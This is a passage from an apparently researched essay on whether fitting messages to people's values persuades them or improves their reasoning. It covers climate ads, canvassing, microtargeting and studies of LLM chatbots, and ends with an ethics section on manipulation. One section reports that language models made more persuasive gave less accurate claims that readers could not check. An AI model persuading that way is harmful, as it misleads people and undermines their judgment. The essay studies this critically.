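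The videos used speakers whom conservatives might trust and appealed to values conservatives might share. Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general, talked about the threat rising seas pose to military bases. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical Christian, described clean energy as "protecting our way of life". Bob Inglis, the Republican who lost his seat after calling for climate action, promised jobs and wealth without bigger government. The fourth speaker was Jerry Taylor, the Republican president of a centrist think tank.

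After the campaign, the researchers surveyed 1,600 people, half of them from ZIP codes where the ads ran. They had surveyed a different 1,600 people beforehand, so no earlier questionnaire had drawn this group's attention to the subject. The table shows the percentage who agreed with two statements.

| | Republicans without ads | Republicans with ads | Democrats without ads | Democrats with ads |
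|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33 | 40 | 87 | 93 |
| Humans are causing it | 19 | 29 | 76 | 85 |

The largest difference among Republicans was in the share who thought warming will harm future generations, which was 41 percent with the ads and 25 percent without them.

These effects are surprisingly large. Researchers usually pay people to read messages in survey experiments, yet the best message in Voelkel and colleagues' megastudy raised belief in climate change by only about 3 points. Goldberg expected less from ads that people scroll past. In Jacobo (2021), *Tailoring climate change messaging for conservatives could shift understanding of crisis*, he said it is often hard to persuade people durably when they give a message only "shallow engagement".

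Chance may explain part of these differences. The second survey included 540 Republicans. If half of them lived where the ads ran, the margin of error is about 8 points either way for the 7-point difference in the table, about 7 for the 10-point difference, and about 8 for the 16-point difference over future generations. The real margins are probably wider, because the researchers randomly assigned ZIP codes instead of individuals, and neighbors tend to think alike. The ads probably changed some minds, but the true effects could be far smaller than the headline figures.

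Election campaigns give another reason for caution. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero. Climate messages could have more effect, because a moderate Republican may be less settled about the climate than most voters are about their party by the time of a general election.

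The ads also did little to reduce polarization. Goldberg and his colleagues attribute their overall results to Republicans changing their minds, but Democrats who got the ads were also more likely to accept both statements. The gap between the parties on whether humans are causing warming was 57 points without the ads and 56 with them. On whether warming is real, it was 54 points without the ads and 53 with them.

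This experiment can't show whether matching contributed to the result. Every video contained climate information, a congenial speaker and a congenial value, and the other ZIP codes got no climate ads from the campaign. A general who says that rising seas threaten 19 bases gives viewers a fact that might worry people of either party. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed at least three more sets of videos: one with the same speakers and no appeal to conservative values, one with the appeal and ordinary speakers, and one with neither. They would also have needed many more people, because with 270 Republicans per version they couldn't reliably tell a 10-point effect from a 5-point one.

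### Trump on YouTube

In another field trial, described in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023), Larsen and colleagues spent about $100,000 in October 2021 showing YouTube users a 27-second video of Donald Trump recommending Covid vaccines in Fox News interviews. They randomly chose which counties would get the ad, then compared how many people actually got vaccinated in counties with and without it.

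Counties with the ad recorded 103 more vaccinations on average. Across about a thousand counties, this adds up to roughly 104,000 more vaccinations at about a dollar each, which would be cheap compared with most public health spending. But if the ad had no effect, chance would still produce an increase at least this large about one time in ten. The margin of error runs from about 50 fewer vaccinations per county to about 260 more.

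Vaccination records have an advantage over the survey experiments with party leaders because they cover everyone in a county. They would therefore also reflect any Democrats whom Trump put off, as his endorsement did in Baxter-King and colleagues' 2020 experiment. The records can't show why the ad worked, if it did. Some viewers may have trusted Trump, while others may only have needed a reminder, which an ordinary vaccine ad could have given them.

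### Canvassers who listen for values

Canvassers can ask people what they value, while advertisers have to guess. Kalla, Levine and Broockman (2022) tested appeals tailored in conversation in *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, a preregistered field experiment on abortion with 1,034 voters. They worked with Planned Parenthood of Northern New England, which provides reproductive health care and campaigns for abortion rights. Its 52 canvassers listened for individual voters' moral values and fitted their appeals to what they heard.

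Joshua Kalla told KFF Health News that the canvassers worked a voter's values into a story they shared. If a voter keeps saying that government should leave families alone, the canvasser might tell her about a friend who made the decision privately with her husband and her doctor. If the next voter talks about looking after people in trouble, the canvasser can tell the same story but focus on how frightened the friend was. This is tailoring in the strict sense, and it avoids the mistake of assuming that every conservative puts purity first.

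The conversations had large effects on people's interest in taking action, but Kalla, Levine and Broockman found only "some evidence" that views on abortion policy changed. A voter who already supports abortion rights can become more interested in acting without changing her mind. The result is therefore more encouraging for organizations trying to mobilize supporters than for those trying to win over opponents. The conversations also concerned a moral question, not a disputed fact about risk.

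The moral values may not explain why the conversations in Maine did better than the long conversations about abortion in an earlier study, which had no effect. The two studies used different canvassers and different voters, and the Maine conversations also included patient listening and a personal story. Kalla told The Assembly that "it doesn't matter who the canvasser is" as long as the story is really good, and he gives the story much of the credit for this kind of canvassing in general.

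To find out, researchers could train half the canvassers to listen for values and the other half to have an equally long, friendly conversation with a story they never adapt. The two groups would be hard to keep distinct, because a good canvasser adapts to people without instruction. Some features that make a doorstep conversation realistic, such as the freedom to respond to what the voter says, also make it hard to tell what worked.

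### Is more personal data worth having?

Political campaigns have collected personal data for years in the hope of microtargeting, which means choosing a different message for each small group or individual. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured the benefit in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. They tested political ads on a sample of Americans and used machine learning to predict which ad would work best on which people. They compared this targeting with simpler strategies, such as showing everyone the ad that had done best overall.

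When all the ads were about the same policy, microtargeting was at least 70 percent more persuasive on average than the alternatives. The advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that used microtargeting to choose which policy to talk about. A 70 percent increase in a small effect is still small. For example, if an ordinary ad shifts opinion by 2 points, the targeted one would shift it by 3.4.

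More surprisingly, matching messages to several personal attributes worked no better than matching them to one. The attributes included ideology, age and moral values, according to MIT Sloan. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works." That sounds harsher than the results, since matching on a single attribute did help. But he and his colleagues found no reason to build detailed profiles of voters.

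The computer chose ads by their results in the earlier tests, without any theory about why an ad should suit a person. This was a favorable test of value matching, because if people with different moral values had responded very differently to the available ads, the computer could have used those differences to choose ads for them. But it could only choose from existing ads, and perhaps none of them appealed strongly to a particular value.

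### Messages written for one reader

A language model removes that limit because it can write a new message for every reader at almost no cost. To learn whether personalization helps, an experimenter has to compare a personalized message with a general one written by the same model.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write messages using up to nine political and demographic attributes. Some messages were written for the reader's actual attributes, some for incorrect attributes, and some for a general audience. All three kinds persuaded people compared with a control group, but the correctly targeted messages were no more persuasive than the general ones.

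None of those attributes was a measured moral value. A model given the description "60-year-old Republican woman" has to infer what the reader cares about, and it may rely on a stereotype. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with critics that their own study hadn't shown personalization to be ineffective in general. They had tested one model with one set of instructions, and they expected later experiments to find some benefit.

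Argyle and colleagues tested customized messages and conversations with a language model in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). The AI argued against people's positions and shifted their attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, except in one version of the conversation about immigration. Neither customizing the message nor discussing the issue with people did demonstrably better than giving everyone the same text.

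A much larger project, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), did find a tiny benefit from personalization. In total, 76,977 British adults took part in experiments with 19 language models covering 707 political issues. A conversation with a model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points out of 100. Personalization added 0.43 points (margin of error 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth as much. None of the personalization methods tested added more than 1 point.

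This was a fuller test of personalization than one based on age and party. In the simplest version, the researchers gave the model the person's initial opinion and a written explanation of it. Other versions used models trained on these answers and nine demographic and political details. A written explanation often reveals what someone values. For example, a farmer who writes that carbon taxes punish villages like his reveals more about his values than a party label would. But the researchers didn't give the models a direct measure of anyone's values.

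Experiments can easily miss benefits this small. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment would need about 53,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. Adjusting for people's starting opinions would greatly reduce that number, but a few thousand participants would still be too few. The studies that found no advantage are therefore consistent with the one that found a very small advantage.

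Hackenburg and colleagues also told the models to use particular styles of argument, including moral reframing. Moral reframing did worse than simply telling the models to be persuasive. Telling them to provide facts and evidence did best, raising the effect of a conversation from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Under that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Moral reframing may have done badly because a model that uses its few turns to discuss loyalty or fairness has less room for evidence.

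The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. People seem to have responded to how much evidence there appeared to be, and a reader can't easily check 25 claims during a nine-minute conversation. The models date from May 2025 or earlier, and today's much stronger ones may be better at both personalizing messages and getting facts right.

### Where personalization has done better

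Other experiments have found more benefit from personalization. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes a debate experiment in which a language model became significantly better at changing people's minds when it knew their basic demographics and politics, while human debaters given the same information did not improve. In other work, messages that ChatGPT adapted to a reader's psychological profile were generally more persuasive than unadapted ones, even when the reader knew that an AI had written them.

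Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon and colleagues matched political ads to personality and asked people how persuasive they found them. They estimated that correcting a typical mismatch between ad and personality would lead about 2.5 more people in every hundred to rate an ad above the middle of the scale. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), Carrella, Simchon and colleagues found that pop-up warnings didn't remove the advantage of matched ads.

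But people can call an ad persuasive without being persuaded by it, much as in the Norwegian experiment on climate appeals. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites recent experiments in which changing an AI's emotional language or apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect how much they gave to charity.

Donations are a more demanding test, and *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) used them to compare general appeals with appeals targeted at the reader's demographic group. The targeted appeals raised more money than the general ones in only one of its two studies. Appeals targeted at the wrong group did worse than general ones in both studies.

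That makes accuracy important. If a correct match added 0.4 points to a message's effect and a wrong one took away 2, a campaign would have to guess correctly five times out of six to do as well as it would with a general message. Reinero and colleagues found a modest benefit from matching climate messages to people's own top moral value, but they asked people what that value was. Few campaigns can do that at scale, though a chatbot could.

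### A chatbot with a moral questionnaire

In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) gave a language model information about each person's moral values, which most of these experiments lacked. In November 2024, American adults completed a moral foundations questionnaire, and the researchers randomly assigned 2,877 of them to a conversation with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to no conversation. The researchers told the model to argue for transgender rights using the values each person held most strongly. Someone who scored high on loyalty might hear about families who stood by a transgender relative, and someone who scored high on authority might hear about the position of medical associations.

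People who had the conversation rated their feelings toward transgender people 4 to 5 points warmer on a 100-point scale. On the other measures of support, the effects ranged from 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations. A week later the effects had shrunk, and most were no longer distinguishable from zero. Twelve percent of people dropped out during the conversation, compared with under 2 percent in the comparison group. If those who left were mostly opponents of transgender rights, the conversation would appear to increase support more than it did. The researchers adjusted for this, but under the most pessimistic assumptions only the effect on people's intentions to act remains.

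The experiment compared these conversations with no conversation, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of matching. In the transcripts, the model also did less matching than its instructions called for. It emphasized fairness more than any other value in about nine out of ten conversations, whoever it was talking to. It used both of a person's top two values in 36 percent of conversations and neither in 16 percent. People who cared more about purity, loyalty or authority heard somewhat more about those values, but still heard mostly about fairness and care.

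Among those who had the conversation, feelings warmed more when the model's arguments fitted the person's values. People whose top two values were both matched warmed by about 5 points more than people with no match. Crabtree and colleagues treat this as suggestive because they didn't randomly assign how well the arguments matched. A participant who is already warming to the argument may give friendlier, fuller answers that help the model find the right values. The researchers adjusted for how engaged people were, but an engagement rating won't capture everything about how a conversation went.

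People who valued purity, loyalty and authority, the audience moral reframing is supposed to reach, changed their attitudes less than other people did. This may be because the model kept talking to them about fairness, or because they were harder to persuade on this issue whatever the argument. A comparison group that talked for just as long with a model that had no information about their values would have helped to decide between these explanations.

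An AI can also influence people's values without adapting to them. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two models. One always reasoned from fixed moral rules and the other from overall consequences. Two weeks later, people still leaned toward the principles of the model they had talked to (the groups differed by d = 0.53 on one measure and d = 0.73 on the other). They answered the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. If the effect is real, people's values are less fixed than value matching assumes, and a long conversation may change the values a message is meant to fit.

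There is still little direct evidence on whether AI can usefully tailor messages to people's values. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most experiments in this area gave everyone the same message.

### Arguments that change minds online

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users who change their minds award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) is an observational study of exchanges on the forum from 2013 to 2015. A language model labeled each comment for 19 values, such as achievement, and the researchers then measured how closely the two people's values matched.

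Comments earned deltas more often when the commenter and the original poster expressed more similar values over the whole conversation. The odds of a delta were about 32 percent lower for each standard deviation of extra distance between their values. The values in the opening post and the first reply were not significantly related to success. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh think successful commenters may gradually emphasize what the other person cares about.

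The same pattern could arise if persuasion caused the match in values. Suppose a user argues that cities should ban cars because of pollution, and a commenter replies that disabled people need cars to live independently. If the argument convinces her, she will probably start talking about independence too, and her values will look closer to the commenter's because he changed her mind. The measure covers the whole conversation, so it can't distinguish this from a case where the commenter persuaded her by adapting his argument to her values.

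Conversation length causes a similar problem. Successful exchanges in this part of the study averaged 3.8 comments and unsuccessful ones 2.6. A longer exchange gives both people time to mention more values, and a user who finds an argument promising has more reason to keep replying. The researchers chose not to adjust for length because a longer conversation might be part of how values come to align. The labeling model also rated each comment with the earlier ones as context, so it could have attributed one person's values to the other.

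One of their results avoids most of this difficulty. They compared the original post with commenters' usual values, estimated from what the commenters had written in other discussions, so a change of mind during the conversation can't have produced the match. The relation was much weaker on this measure, with odds about 8 percent lower for each standard deviation of distance. This result still doesn't establish cause, because commenters choose which posts to answer and may know more about subjects that engage their own values.

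Settling the matter would take an experiment on the forum. Researchers could suggest the same argument to every commenter, fit the wording to the poster's values for a randomly chosen half, and compare how many deltas each half earns.

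## Does a matched message improve reasoning or only change opinions?

Most experiments on value-matched messages measure whether people agree more with a claim, nearly always one that the researchers consider sound. They don't measure whether people's new opinions are better supported than their old ones. Deltas on ChangeMyView have the same limitation, because they record only that someone changed their mind.

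Suppose a listener hears 100 sound and 100 unsound claims about a risk. She accepts 40 of the sound claims and 20 of the unsound ones. A communicator then presents similar claims in a way that fits her values. The table shows two possible results. A judgment is correct if she accepts a sound claim or rejects an unsound one.

| | Sound claims accepted | Unsound claims accepted | Difference | Correct judgments out of 200 |
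|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| After, if she only becomes more agreeable | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| After, if she discriminates better | 60 | 20 | 40 | 140 |

A listener who accepts 20 more sound claims after a matched message may be reasoning better, or she may only have become more agreeable. An experiment that used only sound claims would show the same success in both cases. But if she has only become more agreeable, she also accepts 20 more unsound claims and is right as often as before.

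Psychologists often analyze such judgments with signal detection theory, which assumes that each claim strikes the listener as more or less convincing and that she accepts every claim above some threshold. Her discrimination is the difference between how convincing sound and unsound claims seem to her on average, measured in standard deviations. If her impressions follow bell curves, that difference is 0.59 before the message, 0.51 if she becomes more agreeable and 1.09 if she discriminates better. If she only lowered her threshold until she accepted 60 of the sound claims, she would also accept about 37 of the unsound ones.

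A listener who becomes more agreeable can be right more often if most of the claims she hears are sound. If 90 of every 100 are sound, she judges 60 correctly, up from 44. If only 10 are sound, she also judges 60 correctly, but that is down from 76. A health agency that publishes only sound information might therefore be content to make people more agreeable. But those people also hear from sellers of quack cures, who can fit their messages to an audience's values too.

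In the geoengineering experiment, everyone rated the same climate study, so a higher rating could mean that people judged the study more fairly or that they accepted evidence more readily. The Zika experiment came closer to measuring whether people could tell true claims from false ones, because it tested their knowledge and found that they accepted more false statements when fear of the virus suited their side. This is evidence that a partisan meaning can make people less accurate, but it doesn't show that a congenial meaning makes them more accurate.

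### Strong and weak arguments

Persuasion researchers have a standard test of whether people notice the quality of an argument. They write a strong case and a weak case for the same conclusion and randomly assign people to read one. If readers are thinking about the arguments, the strong case should persuade them much more than the weak one.

Richard Petty and Duane Wegener (1998) tested matched messages in *Matching Versus Mismatching Attitude Functions*. Some people choose products for the image the products project, and others for quality. Petty and Wegener gave both groups strong or weak arguments about image or quality. Argument strength made more difference when the arguments addressed what the reader cared about, which suggests that people examine matched messages more closely.

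If matching makes people scrutinize arguments more closely, it should help strong arguments and hurt weak ones. Suppose 55 percent of people accept a strong unmatched argument and 45 percent accept a weak one. With matching, the figures might be 62 and 38 percent. Teeny, Siev and colleagues (2021), in *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion*, note that most researchers have concluded that matching is good for persuasion, but they also describe cases in which it backfired. Closer scrutiny of weak arguments is one possible cause.

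Another possible explanation for the successes is that matched arguments persuade because they seem better to the reader. *Cognitive processing and the functional matching effect in persuasion* describes two experiments on this idea. In one, participants read arguments for voting that appealed to expressing one's values, to fitting in with other people, or to both. If a match makes any argument seem better, weak arguments gain as well, and the figures in the example might be 62 and 52 percent. Matching would then have raised agreement without helping people tell strong arguments from weak ones.

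Both explanations could be true, each for different readers. A match might get a bored reader to pay attention but only flatter one who was already paying attention. To tell which effect they have produced, researchers need to include weak arguments, because an experiment with only the strong argument would show an increase from 55 to 62 percent in either case.

It's also unclear how far results about products and voting apply to climate change or vaccines. Opinions on those issues can damage friendships, which a choice of product rarely does. Readers who examine evidence more closely also don't necessarily judge it more fairly, since they may be looking for a reason to reject it.

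Much of the research on matching aims to make messages more persuasive rather than to improve reasoning. In *Strengthening personalized matching by targeting persuasive messages to strong traits*, Briñol, Burton and colleagues review evidence on how sure people are of their own traits, and how communicators can use this to make matched appeals more persuasive. A campaigner would find this useful whether or not the campaign's claims were true.

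### Self-affirmation and unwelcome evidence

If self-affirmation theory is right, reminding people of their worth in an unrelated part of life should make them better at telling strong evidence from weak. Experiments on self-affirmation test the effect of reducing a threat, not of making the evidence more attractive.

In one of three experiments Cohen and colleagues ran in 2000, 72 students who strongly supported or opposed the death penalty read a four-page scientific report that contradicted their view. Beforehand, some wrote about a trait or value that mattered to them, while the rest listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. Those who had written about a trait or value responded more favorably to the report, but their attitudes to the death penalty shifted by 1.74 points on a 13-point scale, hardly more than the 1.56 points in the comparison group.

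A stronger form of affirmation did change attitudes. The researchers gave 80 other students a test of how well they could read people's expressions and told half they had scored in the top 5 percent. After reading the report, 62 percent of the praised students moved at least two points toward it on a seven-point scale, compared with 40 percent of those who were given no result.

The researchers had invented two versions of the report. Supporters of the death penalty read that murder rates were higher after adopting it in 12 of 14 states, while opponents read that they were lower. Both versions described the same methods, so a fair reader should have given them similar weight. But they can't both be true, so if both groups become more willing to believe what they read, at least one is moving away from the truth. The experiments show that people became more open to evidence that seemed strong,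 but not that their beliefs became more accurate.

The third experiment, with 64 students, used a written debate about abortion. After reading it, some students wrote about their most important value and others about a value that mattered little to them. Everyone then rated the two debaters on qualities such as intelligence and bias:

| Average rating out of 9 | Debater on the student's own side | Debater on the other side | Difference |
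|---|---|---|---|
| No affirmation | 6.17 | 4.43 | 1.74 |
| Affirmation | 5.76 | 4.76 | 1.00 |

Students in the affirmation group favored their own side less, mainly because they became more critical of the debater they agreed with. The small rise in ratings of the opponent could easily have been due to chance. Greater criticism of their own side is a more convincing sign of fairness than agreement with an unwelcome report, because an agreeable mood should have raised both ratings. But Cohen and colleagues used the most persuasive arguments they could find for each side. Because the debate included no weak arguments, they couldn't tell whether the students had become better at judging arguments or only less loyal to their side.

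In *Motivated Resistance to Counterattitudinal Arguments*, Correll (2000) varied the strength of arguments about raising tuition fees. Students read some arguments that supported their own view and some that opposed it. Without self-affirmation, they rejected the strong opposing arguments and failed to distinguish them from the weak ones. Students who had affirmed themselves rated the strong opposing arguments more positively.

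Correll's result resembles the bottom row of the first table and is the best evidence here that reducing a threat can improve discrimination. Affirmation reduced biased evaluation only among students who thought the issue was important, as the theory predicts. If the same holds for climate change, the result supports Kahan's idea of neutralizing a hostile meaning more than that of supplying a congenial one. But students know they will have to pay higher fees, so their resistance may have had more to do with money than with membership in a cultural group.

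### When affirmation works, and when it doesn't

Cohen, Sherman and colleagues (2007), in *Bridging the Partisan Divide*, found that affirmation worked only under certain conditions. In their study, 43 patriotic American students wrote about either living up to an important personal value or failing to. The students then answered questions that emphasized either standing up for their beliefs or being rational. Finally, they read an invented report arguing that US foreign policy had helped to create the conditions for the September 11 attacks.

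Among students whose questions emphasized their beliefs, those who had written about living up to a value rated the report more favorably (6.40 out of 9, compared with 5.22). Writing that essay made no significant difference among students whose questions emphasized being rational (5.70 compared with 5.96).

Each version of this experiment had about 11 students. The comparison group had also just described a personal failure, so we can't tell whether affirmation made people more open or thinking about failure made them more defensive. In a later experiment on negotiating over abortion law, affirmation made people less willing to compromise when the researchers had emphasized the goal of compromise. Other researchers have found that affirmation can make people process information more shallowly, which would probably make them worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

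Larger tests have been discouraging. In *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, Lyons, Farhart and colleagues combined 11 experiments by eight research teams. They asked other researchers for unpublished studies and included every one they received, regardless of its results. The outcomes ranged from conspiracy beliefs to opinions about climate change. Affirmation had little effect, even on the people whose political identities it should have protected.

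Across all the experiments, the effect on people facing a threat differed from the effect on others by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error from −12 to +8. Lyons and colleagues warn against relying too much on this average because the experiments measured very different things. In their tables, only one of 23 estimates has a margin of error that clearly excludes zero, about as many as chance would produce.

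They also list 13 earlier published experiments on political topics, and half of the samples had 115 people or fewer. Many of the results were only just statistically significant, and each tended to depend on a different condition, such as how strongly participants identified as American. Two British experiments on climate change had about 90 students each. In one, reflecting on values increased acceptance of information about human-caused warming, but in the other it polarized people's views on the environment.

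These failures count against self-affirmation as a general remedy for political bias, but they don't directly contradict Correll's findings. Five of the 11 experiments gave people no new information to judge, and the others mostly tested whether affirmation changed opinions, not whether people distinguished strong arguments from weak ones. Lyons and colleagues recommend repeating the original experiments exactly, with much larger samples. Correll's experiment would be a good one to start with.

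### Clearer facts and different goals

Self-affirmation is an indirect way to get people to accept facts. A communicator could simply present the facts more clearly, and Nyhan and Reifler (2017), in *The roles of information deficits and identity threat*, compared the two approaches in three experiments. (These are also three of the 11 that Lyons and colleagues collected, so they aren't additional evidence about affirmation.)

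The largest experiment tested 1,000 Americans in October 2008. The previous year, the US government had sent more troops to Iraq, and insurgent attacks had fallen sharply. This was unwelcome news for people who wanted the troops to leave. Some participants saw a graph of the fall in attacks, some did a self-affirmation exercise, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then said whether attacks had increased or decreased.

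Among people who wanted the troops to leave, both the graph and the affirmation exercise made answers more accurate. Based on the published coefficients, the improvement was 0.61 standard deviations for the graph alone, 0.38 for affirmation alone and 0.44 for the two together. These estimates are too uncertain to show that the graph worked better than affirmation. Affirmation should have increased the graph's effect if people had been rejecting the graph because it threatened them, but there is no sign that it did.

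Affirmation alone helped, which is surprising because it contained no information about Iraq. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that some people already suspected the right answer but felt uncomfortable giving it. This fits Kahan's point that survey answers can express loyalty as well as belief. If this explanation is right, a matched message might also make people more willing to report what they already know, and a researcher could mistake that for learning.

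Nyhan and Reifler's graphs reduced mistaken beliefs in all three experiments, and in the third, on global temperatures, a graph worked better than the same information in words. Yu and Opfer's colored lines also helped people read data correctly, whatever their politics. One advantage of clear presentation is that communicators don't need to know anyone's values. But Nyhan and Reifler's graphs were accurate, and a clear graph of misleading figures might be just as persuasive.

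Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots were more persuasive but less accurate when they focused on facts, so their persuasiveness is not evidence that factual conversation helps people tell sound claims from unsound ones.

A communicator could also try to change people's goals when they read. *What Motivates Reasoning* reports three experiments on the idea that people argue for their side when politics feels like a debate. Labeling information "political" motivated people to argue against it, and their opinions polarized. Without the label, the researchers found no sign of this motive. These results suggest an easy precaution, which is to avoid introducing a scientific finding as part of a political fight. An article that says conservatives should welcome a climate study may lead them to see the study as political.

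Asking people to be rational is less promising. In a pilot study by Cohen and colleagues, a researcher wore a white lab coat and said the study was about rational judgment. Patriotic students still rated a report on foreign policy lower than unpatriotic students did. The difference disappeared only when the researcher wore a small American flag and students wrote about living up to a value. The study was small, and a lab coat gives people little reason to be accurate. Paying them for correct answers would give them a stronger reason and help show whether they had been hiding what they believed.

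In *When and How Different Motives Can Drive Motivated Political Reasoning*, Bayes, Druckman and colleagues (2020) compared climate messages matched to three motives: being accurate, upholding one's values and following the norms of one's group. Messages that appealed to values had little effect unless the researchers had first prompted people to think about their values. Campaigners usually can't count on people having just done that. The result also concerns how far opinions moved, so it doesn't settle which motive makes people better judges of evidence.

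### A decisive experiment

To find out whether value matching improves reasoning, researchers would need to vary the quality of the evidence, its conclusion and how they present it. They could write short reports of climate studies, half of them sound and half with a serious flaw, such as a biased sample. Each report would have two versions that describe the same methods, as in the death penalty experiments. One version would conclude that warming is more dangerous than scientists had thought, and the other that it is less dangerous.

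Each report would come with a remedy or moral appeal that matched the reader's values, one that conflicted with them, or a neutral introduction. The neutral version is essential for separating the benefit of a matched message from the harm of a mismatched one. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance* points out that studies commonly confuse the two, and its two experiments show that mismatching can reduce persuasion. The reports should be identical in all three versions, and independent experts should agree on which are sound without knowing which conclusion readers will see.

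These invented figures show the percentage of hierarchical individualists who might accept each kind of report:

| | Sound, more dangerous | Flawed, more dangerous | Sound, less dangerous | Flawed, less dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral introduction | 40 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Matched, if people only become more agreeable | 60 | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| Matched, if people reason better | 65 | 25 | 70 | 30 |

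With the neutral introduction, people are 30 points more likely to accept a report if they like its conclusion. If they become more willing to accept unwelcome reports, that gap falls to 10 points, which could look like less bias. But they still accept sound reports only 20 points more often than flawed ones. If they instead reason better, that difference doubles to 40 points, and they also become more critical of flawed reports that they like.

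Including both conclusions also helps answer the Bayesian objection that it can be reasonable to judge evidence by what one already believes. Someone who doubts that warming is dangerous could reasonably be more skeptical of a report that says it is. But her doubts don't explain why a matched introduction would make her better at spotting a biased sample.

The researchers would calculate the same scores for egalitarian communitarians, since a message that helps one group could make the other less careful. They would measure polarization separately and test people again a few weeks later with new reports and no matched introductions. If people had learned to judge evidence more fairly, some of the improvement should remain. The researchers could also show other participants a clear graph or pay them for correct judgments, to test whether value matching works better than methods that don't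 depend on anyone's values.

Such an experiment is feasible. If people's discrimination scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 390 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point improvement over the neutral introduction. To have the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the two cultural groups in how much matching helps, they would need about 780 people from each group for each version. With three versions, the total would be about 4,700 people, roughly a third as many as took part in Voelkel and colleagues' megastudy.

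## The ethics of fitting evidence to values

If researchers ran this experiment and found that value matching helps people tell sound studies from flawed ones, some people would still object to it. A listener might resent learning that someone had studied her values and chosen words to suit them, even if every word was true. Others might object that the speaker was only pretending to share those values, or that people who receive different messages can't debate them together.

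One example can test most of these objections. Two journalists write articles for the owner of the small firm, who resents regulation. Both report the same sound climate study, and both mention geoengineering because they expect her to like it. The first journalist describes it honestly, with the kind of detail Skuce collected. She reports that David Keith, a Harvard scientist who wants people to take geoengineering seriously, thinks that about twenty modified business jets could cool the planet by spraying sulfuric acid into the upper atmosphere, for around $1 billion a year. She adds that Keith calls this "a brutally ugly technical fix" and warns that it would leave some farmers worse off and could, at worst, lead to war. The second journalist repeats the claim from the story in Kahan's experiment that geoengineering will spare businesses the cost of regulation, and he mentions no risks.

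### Does matching bypass reason?

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Some think a manipulator bypasses the other person's ability to reason, as a subliminal image would. Robert Noggle thinks a manipulator tries to get someone to make a mistake, such as believing something false or feeling more afraid than the danger warrants. Others emphasize pressure short of a threat, as when a friend sulks until he gets his way.

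If the second journalist knows that he is exaggerating, he is a manipulator on Noggle's account. The honest journalist is harder to judge. As Kahan says, the choice of remedy has no logical bearing on whether the earth is warming. If she hopes that liking the remedy will lead the firm owner to believe in the warming, she is counting on a mistake, even though every sentence in her article is true. She is not counting on one if she hopes only that the owner will read to the end and judge the study on its merits.

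Neither article puts much pressure on the firm owner. One message in the experiment on trust in scientists came closer to pressuring its readers. It told conservatives that most conservatives have confidence in scientists, which suggests that those who don't are at odds with their group.

The charge of bypassing reason comes mainly from the debate over nudges. The economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a change to the setting in which people choose that predictably alters what they do without removing any options, such as putting fruit at eye level in a supermarket. Parmer's *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* describes nudging as working through people's tendencies to use particular mental shortcuts when deciding. The worry is that this undermines their ability to reason well.

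A matched article resembles a nudge. The firm owner can still reject the climate study, but the journalist has made that less likely by mentioning something other than the evidence. Critics think this is disrespectful, because respecting people as rational agents means giving them reasons.

### No presentation is neutral

Defenders of nudges often reply that nobody can avoid them. Every news article has an author, a headline and a place on the page, and all of these affect how readers take it. A plain style doesn't remove this influence. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, describes a historian who states only facts but chooses the ones that flatter a favorite figure.

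This reply is partly right, but it doesn't excuse either journalist. An editor has to choose some headline, but that doesn't justify a misleading one. The journalists also didn't have to mention a remedy. In Kahan's experiment, people were about as divided over the climate study after reading about traffic lights as after reading about geoengineering. The reply applies better to the choice of messenger, since somebody has to deliver the evidence.

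### Removing a threat

Kahan defends matching on the grounds that it restores reasoning. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, when information affirms people's group identities, they "engage open-mindedly with evidence that challenges their existing beliefs". McKenna agrees. He thinks the firm owner's values had kept her from recognizing good evidence, and that the frame removes this obstacle. If she then accepts that climate change is serious, she does so because of the evidence, and her change of mind is rational.

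That depends on how she reasons after she reads the article. McKenna himself warns that a message full of good arguments may persuade someone only because it suits her politics, and the same could be true of a message framed to fit her values. Correll's experiment on tuition fees gives Kahan some support, but it used self-affirmation, not a message matched to the listener's values.
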